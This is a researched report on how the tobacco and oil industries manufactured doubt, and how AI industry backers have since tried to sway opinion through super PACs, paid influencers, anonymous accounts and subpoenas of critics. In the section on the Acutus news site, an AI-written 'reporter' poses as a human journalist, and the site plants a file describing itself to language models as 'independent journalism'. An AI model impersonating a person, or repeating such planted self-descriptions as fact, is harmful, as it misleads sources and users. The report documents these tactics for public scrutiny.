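The companies' own papers show that they created doubt deliberately. In a 1969 memo quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*, an employee of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Fred Panzer, an industry official, reviewed the effort in a confidential memo, *The Roper Proposal* (1972). For nearly twenty years, he wrote, the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying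 it". He wrote that the strategy had worked in court, where the companies had not lost a case, and had allowed "an orderly retreat" in politics. But it was failing with the public, and he warned that judges, jurors and elected officials would eventually come to share the public's view.

Outsiders could not read any of this until much later. In 1994 a whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and one set reached a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to have the papers removed from the university's library and lost. Lawsuits then forced the release of many more. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that cigarette companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered them to pay for advertisements correcting the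 record. After years of appeals, the first ran in newspapers and on television in November 2017, almost 64 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

### What the tobacco campaign achieved

*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects decades of polls on what people believed. *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* (Blizzard) sets Gallup's smoking figures beside the dates of new laws. The table combines data from both.

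| Year | Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Americans who had smoked in the past week | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 40–45% | No warning labels or advertising ban |
| 1964 | 62% | 40–45% | Surgeon General's report; Congress required warning labels in 1965 |
| 1972 | 71% | 43% | Cigarette advertising on radio and television had ended in 1971 |
| 1989–90 | 94% | 28% | A ban on smoking on short domestic flights had begun in 1988 |

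Tobacco companies did not keep the public from hearing that smoking might cause lung cancer. In June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard or read this, but only 39% believed it, and another 28% had no opinion. Belief rose to 50% by the summer of 1957 and then hardly moved for six years, reaching 53% in July 1963. In March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report, it was 62%.

Those flat years are what we would expect if the campaign was working, but the public may also have had other reasons for doubt. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, even though the companies privately recognised the growing evidence. Some of the public's doubt was therefore reasonable. Smokers also had their own motives for disbelieving bad news about cigarettes. Nobody can say what the polls would have shown if the Plaza meeting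 had not happened.

In later lawsuits the companies argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), called this rewriting history. The polls support him, since almost everyone had heard the charge by 1954 but fewer than half believed it.

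Americans' smoking habits changed later than their beliefs about smoking. Cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 but then recovered, and the share of Americans who smoked did not begin a steady decline until after 1972, when seven in ten already accepted the link with cancer. Addiction explains part of the delay. Blizzard also suggests that limits on marketing and on where people could smoke may have reduced smoking more than warnings did. If so, the companies gained more from delaying those limits than from influencing what people believed about cancer.

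### What ExxonMobil knew and what it advertised

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested whether the oil company told the public the same things about climate change as it told scientists and its own managers. They compared 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*.

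For each document, the two researchers recorded whether its authors accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both or took no position. They separately recorded whether its authors considered the problem serious and whether they considered it solvable. One researcher coded every document, and both coded a random sample of 36 to check whether they agreed.

They did not count every doubt against the company, because climate scientists were also unsure in the 1980s. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

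Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal ones accepted human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Nine of those expressing doubt appeared in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In one, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

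The 80% figure depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 61% of the internal documents that took a position were mixed, and only 17% plainly acknowledged human-caused warming. Exxon's scientists expected warming and were frank about what they didn't know, but the advertorials conveyed mainly their uncertainty. The popular story that Exxon was privately certain and publicly lying is therefore too simple.

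Exxon and Mobil were also separate companies until 1999, so a 1997 Mobil advertisement is poor evidence of what Exxon was telling people. But Mobil had its own reason to know better, because it had helped write a 1995 primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, for an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition.

ExxonMobil replies that it published its climate research openly for decades. Supran and Oreskes agree, but object that the company gave a different message to newspaper readers, who were unlikely to see the journal articles.

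Farrell (2016), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, used software to analyse 40,785 texts that 164 organisations in the campaign against climate science produced between 1993 and 2013. He compared groups that took corporate money with groups that didn't. Common Dreams (2015) names ExxonMobil and the Koch family's foundations as the main funders. According to the New England Skeptical Society's *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015), the funded groups tended to coordinate their messages and cast doubt on the scientific consensus, while the unfunded groups had no such network. One theme that spread among the funded groups was that the climate changes in natural cycles.

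Farrell's results are good evidence that the groups were organised, but weaker evidence that money changed what they wrote, because donors may have picked groups that already agreed with them. He measured what the groups produced, so his data cannot show whether the public believed it.

### Whether party politics mattered more than denial

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2020) think politicians caused the Republican doubts about climate science that people blame on the denial campaign. In *Party Cues in the News*, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage between 1986 and 2014, and found that these doubts followed the appearance of Democratic politicians in climate news. They then ran a survey experiment on 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of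 it. They think voters form their opinions partly by noticing what the other side believes.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced* sets out the wider case. Climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014, and only 8% of articles gave denial equal weight or leaned towards it. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than one in five Republican messages in the news cast doubt on the science. Democrats almost always called for action, and at times they featured in more than half of all climate stories. Al Gore alone appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

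*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) offers some evidence that conservatives picked up their doubts about climate change from political debate rather than from a general dislike of science. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical of climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. The study doesn't show which politicians were responsible.

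Merkley and Stecula make a strong case that climate denial campaigns did not persuade the public directly, but a weaker case that the campaigns did not matter. Their thirty-year averages hide that doubt was most common when the industry most needed it. By their own count, talk of uncertainty featured in close to 45% of coverage during the Kyoto debate in 1997 and in about 10% by 2014. They also concede that the campaigns may well have influenced Republican office holders. That influence would matter even if the public was not persuaded, because just over a third of the Senate can block a treaty.

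The two explanations can also both be true, with think tanks supplying arguments that people were inclined to accept out of party loyalty. *Foundations of climate change denial* cites a recent poll in which only 53% of Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening, and attributes much of this ignorance to organised denial. But a poll can't separate the effect of organised denial from that of party loyalty.

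### Delay was easier than reversal

Cigarette makers never restored the public's belief that smoking was safe. Belief in a link between smoking and lung cancer fell a few percentage points in some years, then rose again. Oil companies and their allies had more success with Republicans, but most Americans still think the government should do more about climate change. Both industries did delay government action, which took much less persuasion because voters who are unsure seldom punish a politician for waiting.

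Politicians can delay action even when voters are worried. Merkley and Stecula point out that few seats in Congress are competitive, so Republicans can vote against most climate measures without much fear of losing. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a review of the research, describes organised opposition to climate science as a significant contributor to blocking policy. According to the review, the Reagan administration attacked environmental regulations openly and provoked a backlash, so opponents concluded that it was safer to attack the science behind the rules. If they were right, companies that dislike AI regulation will seldom argue against safety and will dispute the evidence instead.

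Rich industries can't always hold back public concern. Tobacco and oil are famous cases partly because the evidence against them was so strong and their internal documents became public. Nuclear power companies also had money and, according to Merkley and Stecula, expert consensus on their side. Yet fewer than 10% of the relevant news stories on nuclear power carried a message from experts who shared that consensus, compared with almost 60% for climate change and vaccines. The industry's critics still reached reporters, and many people remain afraid of nuclear power.

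### How far AI fits the pattern

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No cigarette executive in 1954 told the public that his product might kill them. Some critics think such statements serve the AI companies' interests, but whatever the motive, they make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger outright. They also make leaks less powerful. The tobacco papers were devastating because they contradicted what the companies had said in public, whereas a memo in which an AI executive admitted to fearing catastrophe would surprise few people. A memo showing that a company had hidden a failed safety test could still do serious damage.

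But Panzer's strategy did not require denial. An AI company could agree that advanced systems may be dangerous, say that it is too early to regulate them, and pay for research into the question. It might be sincere, and might also be right. One way to distinguish a sincere company from one using Panzer's strategy is to ask what evidence would persuade it to accept a binding rule, since the cigarette makers never treated the evidence they had as sufficient.

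AI companies can raise doubts about catastrophe more easily than cigarette makers could about smoking, because epidemiologists could count smokers' deaths and an AI catastrophe hasn't happened. Warnings about climate change were also once mainly about future harm. In 1979 an Exxon study described a widely held theory that burning fossil fuels would have dramatic effects before 2050. But climate scientists could at least work from well-understood physics, and the IPCC eventually reached a conclusion. No scientific body has reached a comparable conclusion on AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely it is. If Supran and Oreskes applied their method to AI companies today, they would have to treat most expressions of doubt about extinction as reasonable.

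That makes bad faith harder to prove. It also suggests that the AI risk movement lacks a clear official judgment on the danger. Public belief that smoking was harmful stalled while experts seemed divided, then rose sharply when an official committee gave a clear answer. A similar report on AI might help the movement more than years of campaigning, if the evidence justified one.

The most important difference between tobacco and AI may be how fast events move. The tobacco industry's research committee, under a later name, lasted until a legal settlement with American states dissolved it in 1998. AI companies may have only a few years to build anything like it, and a serious accident could change opinion faster than publicists could respond. But a delay of two or three years, which made little difference to the history of smoking, might cover the whole period in which a rule could have prevented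 harm from AI. Leaks and court rulings would also come too late, because they are slow and could not undo an extinction. The first big leak from the tobacco industry took four decades, and Kessler's ruling came twelve years after that.

Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that if leaders of one American party made AI risk their cause and dominated coverage of it, voters in the other party might start to doubt the danger, even without industry lobbying. That gives the movement another reason to keep Republican allies such as Marsha Blackburn.

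## How have AI companies' backers tried to shape opinion?

In August 2025 a group of AI investors and the president of OpenAI began building a political operation against strict AI regulation. Most of its known spending has gone into elections, where it must by law report donors and payments. Contractors for the same network have also offered money to social media personalities, used an automated news site and run anonymous accounts. They did this in secret, and the public knows about it mainly because a journalist and a small nonprofit exposed it.

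### Leading the Future and the cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future, the super PAC at the centre of the operation, had raised $125 million by November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The money came from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders. *The Influence Machine* puts the total at more than $140 million, including pledges.

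The donors want Congress to set a single national framework for AI that would override state laws (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers and help China. A national framework could be strict, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the network had never given concrete details of the standard it wanted, and had supported efforts to overturn state laws while no national standard existed.

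Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. Koltai traced roughly $52 million, of which $20 million went to Think Big, which appeals to Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans.

The operation copies Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, Fairshake raised an enormous sum and spent it opposing candidates who wanted to regulate crypto and supporting friendly candidates from both parties. This could influence politicians even in races where Fairshake spent nothing, because they had seen what happened to others. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes a person familiar with the strategy who described it as a threat to end the career of anyone even slightly critical.

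The same people have been involved in both efforts. Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, often gets credit for designing the crypto strategy, and Fairshake's main spokesman, Josh Vlasto, became co-head of Leading the Future.

Few voters cared much about cryptocurrency, so politicians risked little by giving the industry what it wanted, and Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, didn't need to make voters like it. Pressuring politicians with advertisements is harder on AI because many voters already worry about it, and a politician who gives in may lose more votes than the advertisements would sway. Leading the Future still tried to deter other politicians by attacking one. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's AI safety law.

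### Why the advertisements often leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterm elections and found that they often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both advertisements.

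Koltai connects this silence with polls in which voters of both parties distrust AI. Praising a candidate for supporting AI companies might well lose him votes. But distrust can't be the whole explanation. According to Obsolete, the crypto super PAC's attacks never mentioned crypto. The super PACs that favour stronger AI rules have public opinion on their side, yet they also ran advertisements for and against Trump that didn't mention AI. Any group that wants to win a seat will talk about whatever decides votes in that district.

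These advertisements can change AI policy by changing who sits in Congress, but they can do little to change what viewers think about AI. They also make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible, because a viewer may see the name "American Mission" without knowing that the sponsor cares about AI law.

The money is also hard to follow after it leaves the super PAC. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment. If those companies passed the money to other firms, voters could not tell from public filings who did the work.

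By the autumn the network had become more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation dispute had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI. The groups may also have preferred safe seats because money spent there is almost certain to help someone who will vote on AI laws the following year. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September.

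### Data centres and the charge of Chinese influence

Voters see the AI industry most directly in data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. The network responded with a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support data centres. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent about $400,000 in South Carolina on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The two super PACs linked to Leading the Future eventually spent $4.8 million on Graham.

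Some investors have attacked opponents of data centres by suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) may be funding the opposition. On the technology podcast *All-In*, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as though there "might be a CCP-funded campaign". WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this theory spread among wealthy investors despite a lack of evidence, and that some named particular opponents but could not connect them to China.

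According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), OpenAI reported finding a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in China that had written English posts about data centres making Americans' electricity more expensive. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, so it is well placed to detect this, but it also needs data centres, which gives it a reason to publicise the finding. Writing posts is also very different from paying local activists. Even if all the posts were part of a Chinese influence campaign, nearly all the Americans who object to a data centre could still be worried about their own bills.

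As with the nuclear freeze, opponents used some real foreign activity to cast doubt on a much larger domestic movement.

### Paying for "grassroots" supporters

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, which had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, argues with prominent AI critics under his own name, and Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* suggests that portraying them negatively is part of his job.

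Build American AI has been less open about its supporters. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders later put the number at nearly a million. Transformer found in Google's and Meta's public advertising records that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up. The ads had received 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. That spending comes to about a dollar for each of the first 500,000 advocates.

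Most of the people on the list are probably real, so this is not the crudest kind of astroturfing, but it is unclear what they support. Some of the advertisements told viewers that "Congress must act now", and others asked them to help America "beat China". Someone who wanted strict AI laws could have signed up after seeing the first message. But the letter that the group offered supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Build American AI did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

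Even a list of lukewarm supporters can be useful. The crypto exchange Coinbase created a nonprofit, Stand With Crypto, which graded politicians on their crypto policies and sent supporters to visit Congress. According to Transformer, there was probably never a large group of people who based their votes on crypto policy. But politicians found the industry's demands harder to dismiss when they seemed to come from ordinary constituents, and even reporters who doubted that crypto voters existed had to mention the nonprofit's figures. Build American AI could use its list in the same way.

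### Influencers paid to warn about Chinese AI

The $5,000 offers to video makers mentioned earlier were part of a campaign that the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed in WIRED in May 2026. According to Obsolete, Lorenz learned of it because the organisers tried to recruit her. A marketing agency called SM4, acting on behalf of Build American AI, was offering creators money for TikTok videos about the threat of Chinese AI. An employee of the agency told Lorenz that the goal was to shift public debate subtly.

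The agency wanted women who made videos about family life and had left-leaning viewers. It supplied sample scripts about China taking American jobs, and *The Influence Machine* quotes one that ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would have heard what sounded like the opinion of a woman they liked, with no sign of who had paid for it. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied.

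The evidence for this campaign is strong, since Lorenz saw the offer herself and the agency explained its purpose to her. It shows what Build American AI wanted but gives little indication of whether viewers changed their minds. The scripts presented China as the danger, without denying that AI could be dangerous. This framing could make a pause in American development look reckless even to someone who worried about extinction.

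Other influencer campaigns are harder to trace. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill that would have stopped sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) suspected that someone had coordinated the posts because they were so similar.

That November, Philip Dowdell's Model Republic investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, described a much larger set of posts. Dowdell looked for links on X that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. Some of the final web addresses listed Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm, as the source of the visitor. An old version of the firm's code included terms under which influencers earned fees for clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell found more than 80 influencers and at least two dozen campaigns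 about AI that appeared to run through the firm.

Dowdell's tracking evidence makes it likely that the influencers were earning money, but it usually doesn't identify the client. Only one influencer described a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The campaigns also contradicted one another. Many promoted sales of American chips to China, while Build American AI was paying people to warn about China. Others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Several groups with different interests were probably buying posts from the same influencers, rather than the AI industry running a single campaign. Only three of the articles the influencers promoted favoured caution about AI.

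### The news site without reporters

In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the youth organisation Encode, to ask for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen would accept only written answers. Calvin was suspicious and forwarded a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, campaigns for AI safety and often criticises OpenAI.

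Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he could find no journalist of that name connected with the site. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified the email as fully AI-generated. Johnston then ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. It classified only three articles as human-written.

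Johnston also had better evidence than the results of detection programs, which can be wrong. The site sent parts of its private editing system to every visitor's browser, where anyone could read the code. The system had a button for generating a draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Its records also showed little checking. An automated reviewer listed problems in each draft, and on a typical article someone or something resolved all of them within 44 seconds and published the article about 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

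Johnston concluded that "Michael Chen" was almost certainly a bot. The site appears to have fooled at least one expert. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists.

It is less clear who paid for Acutus. Johnston suspects Novus, a Republican public relations firm, and connects it to Leading the Future through Targeted Victory, a consulting firm. The table breaks his argument into parts.

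| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novus operates Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, was behind two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site; articles often suited Novus's clients | Inferred |
| Novus works for Targeted Victory | Novus lists it as a client | Documented |
| Targeted Victory has ties to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
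| A contractor for Leading the Future used Acutus | Leading the Future said that this appeared to have happened | Largely conceded |
| Leading the Future knowingly paid for articles | Articles repeated its arguments | Inferred; Leading the Future denies knowing about the site |

Johnston's case against Novus is fairly strong. In January, for example, Acutus attacked the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. Drug makers had lobbied for that law, and their trade association was a Novus client. But this example also suggests that Acutus served many customers. Only about 15% of its articles, roughly fourteen, concerned AI.

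After Johnston published, Leading the Future said that it had not heard of Acutus before, that a vendor appeared to have "used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Its account could be true, since large campaigns hire contractors who hire others. The statement also confirms the most important part of Johnston's suspicion, that someone working for the super PAC had used the site.

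Acutus had almost no readers. Johnston found very little about it beyond the site itself, so its articles can hardly have changed public opinion directly. It may have been more effective at putting pressure on critics. For an article about John Sherman, the campaigner who had talked about burning down AI labs, Acutus asked the clients of his video business whether they would keep working with him. It reported that one client had privately indicated that it no longer worked with him. Questions like these could cost a critic money even if nobody read the article.

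The site's makers also seem to have wanted AI systems to read it. They gave AI companies' web crawlers generous access and wrote a file that described the site to language models as "independent journalism". A chatbot that relied on the file might present the site's articles to users as ordinary news, though Johnston did not test this.

Johnston has an obvious interest in embarrassing this political network, which he says had also targeted him with an anonymous account. But he published evidence that other people could check on a public website. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeated his findings on how the site worked and attributed the claims about funding links to him.

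### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

Lorenz and Johnston later reported in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag, that two anonymous X accounts were connected to Build American AI. One account, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who warn about AI. The other, "John Doomer", appeared to belong to one of those people.

"John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" about two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home. Other posts predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and called AI supporters drones. If people working for the network wrote these posts, they were producing the kind of language that its allies blamed for the attack, and readers were hearing that an invented extremist represented a real movement.

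Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that almost everyone who shared the network's anonymous posts, including Vlasto, had ties to Leading the Future, and that OpenAI executive Jason Kwon also shared them. Some posts used pictures of people with Down syndrome to insult critics of the industry. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses the super PAC in its headline of paying for "calls for violence". That accusation goes further than the evidence, because a contractor might have written the rifle post as a crude parody without instruction from the client.

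Build American AI admitted part of the story, saying that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This was the second time within about two months that the network had blamed a contractor. Both explanations may be accurate, but an organisation that hires people to influence opinion is responsible for finding out how they do it.

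Very little is known about how many people such accounts persuade. If mostly insiders shared the posts, as the Tech Oversight Project says, the posts probably reached few undecided voters. They might still have encouraged the industry's staff and supporters to think of their critics as dangerous. It is also unclear from the known cases how common these methods are. Johnston could expose Acutus because its makers left their editing system open to the public, and more careful operators would be much harder to catch.

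### OpenAI's denial

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with the super PAC Leading the Future or with Build American AI, and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June 2026 OpenAI added that the Brockmans had donated personally, that it had no view into the super PAC's operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that the super PAC and OpenAI's policy staff held opposite views on some issues.

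Others doubt this because OpenAI's leaders were involved from the start. Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for such a group, and told WIRED that he had helped set up Leading the Future but no longer helped run it. Brockman told the same magazine that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes them sound less personal. In June, Leamer listed OpenAI among Build American AI's "corporate funders" in a text message to a Transformer reporter, but OpenAI continued to deny funding the group.

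Leamer's message is the most direct evidence against OpenAI, because the director of an organisation should know who pays for it. But he may have loosely counted Brockman's money as OpenAI's. Outsiders can't settle this while Build American AI keeps its donors secret. The public evidence shows that two of OpenAI's most senior people helped create or fund the network, but not that OpenAI paid for the fake accounts or knew about them.

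In Washington, the distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future may not matter much. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's goals as what "OpenAI wants". Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, pointed out that a company can benefit from an executive's personal donation but disown it when it is embarrassing. Obsolete suggests that the denials are really meant for OpenAI's own researchers, who are hard to replace and might object to these tactics.

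OpenAI's June statement also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing. Days later, Build American AI made its admission about the anonymous accounts. Even if OpenAI does not control the network, Brockman could refuse to give it more money until it stops using such methods.

### Who owns the outlets and platforms

A company that controlled a newspaper or a social media platform could influence the debate without paying anyone to post. Several AI developers already own platforms. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and merged it with his AI company, xAI, in 2025. Jeff Bezos has owned *The Washington Post* since 2013. Amazon, which he founded, later invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

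Herman and Chomsky would expect these owners' interests to affect what people read, but ownership alone does not prove that they do. Researchers could check how a newspaper's AI coverage changed after its owner acquired an interest in AI, and compare that with changes at similar papers over the same period. They would need to examine how often the paper reported warnings of catastrophe, whom it quoted, and whether it investigated its owner's companies as hard as it investigated their rivals. Counting favourable articles wouldn't be enough, because coverage of AI has changed everywhere since 2022. Internal instructions to editors would be stronger evidence.

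Platforms are harder to study because their owners hold most of the data. Researchers would want to know whether X or YouTube shows posts warning about AI to fewer people than other posts that attract a similar response. Without that data, they could create matched accounts, post comparable messages for and against AI regulation, and measure how far each spreads.

One recent case counts against the idea that X hides warnings about AI. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message received more than 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete. But Anthropic competes with xAI, so Musk had little reason to suppress the message. An equally alarming resignation from xAI would be a better test.

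## Have companies or governments tried to silence AI critics?

Some people use fake accounts and paid influencers to sway the debate over AI risk. Companies and governments can also make it riskier to take part, by demanding private messages, threatening a former employee's savings or treating protesters as possible terrorists. All three have happened recently in the United States. The documents usually make clear what the company or agency did, but its reasons are much less clear.

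### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, as Nathan Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to their door and served him with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from OpenAI. Calvin is the top lawyer at Encode, the youth organisation that a bot from the Acutus news site contacted the following year. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin himself.

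Encode had opposed OpenAI on two issues. It criticised the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and it supported SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was suing to stop the restructuring. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider who wants to advise the court) that supported some of Musk's arguments in the case.

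*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, reprints the company's nine requests to Encode. Several concern Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. For example, OpenAI asked whether Musk helped to found Encode, gave it money or coordinated its campaigns. Other requests were much broader, covering the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance. The seventh was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not Musk was involved. The legislature was still debating the bill, and the request would have included Calvin's private messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees.

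*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received his subpoena at home in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

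Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was funding or coordinating its critics. On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries. Its suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Kwon added that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate what the other side will hand over. He also described service by a sheriff as standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

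Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, disputed almost all of this. He wrote that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that he knew of three other recipients that had not filed a brief in Musk's case. All the groups he knew of had publicly criticised Musk and campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for twenty years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this.

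Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it, saying this would have to wait. The ruling dealt with Musk's offer, so it did not settle whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's messages about legislation. Calvin's lawyers refused to hand over the messages, and he says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said the time for gathering evidence had ended.

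The Musk lawsuit explains some of the requests but not the one about SB 53. Whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone is less clear. Lee thought the company might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. An executive who sincerely believed Musk was behind every critic would also have subpoenaed these groups. But Kwon could have blamed the lawyers for going too far, and he defended the requests instead. It is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but nobody has proved it.

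### Did the subpoenas deter anyone?

Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode had three full-time employees, and its opponent was the most valuable private company in the world. He kept working on SB 53 but didn't publicly discuss the full demand until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want to distract from it.

According to Field, insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoena. An insurer with no opinion about AI may still turn away a small group that a very rich company has singled out. Without insurance, the group might hesitate to publish anything that could get it sued. Lawyers also cost money, even for a subpoena target with nothing to hide, and Page described the result as a tax on criticising OpenAI.

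The people most likely to go quiet may be those who never received a subpoena. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the messages OpenAI wanted included some to or from its former staff about a bill meant to protect whistleblowers. An employee who read about this might decide not to contact Encode.

The publicity was bad for OpenAI. The demand met both of Hess and Martin's conditions for backfire, since many people thought it was unjust and Calvin's account of it spread widely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He warned that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". SB 53 became law. Johnston did not stop, and six months later he exposed Acutus.

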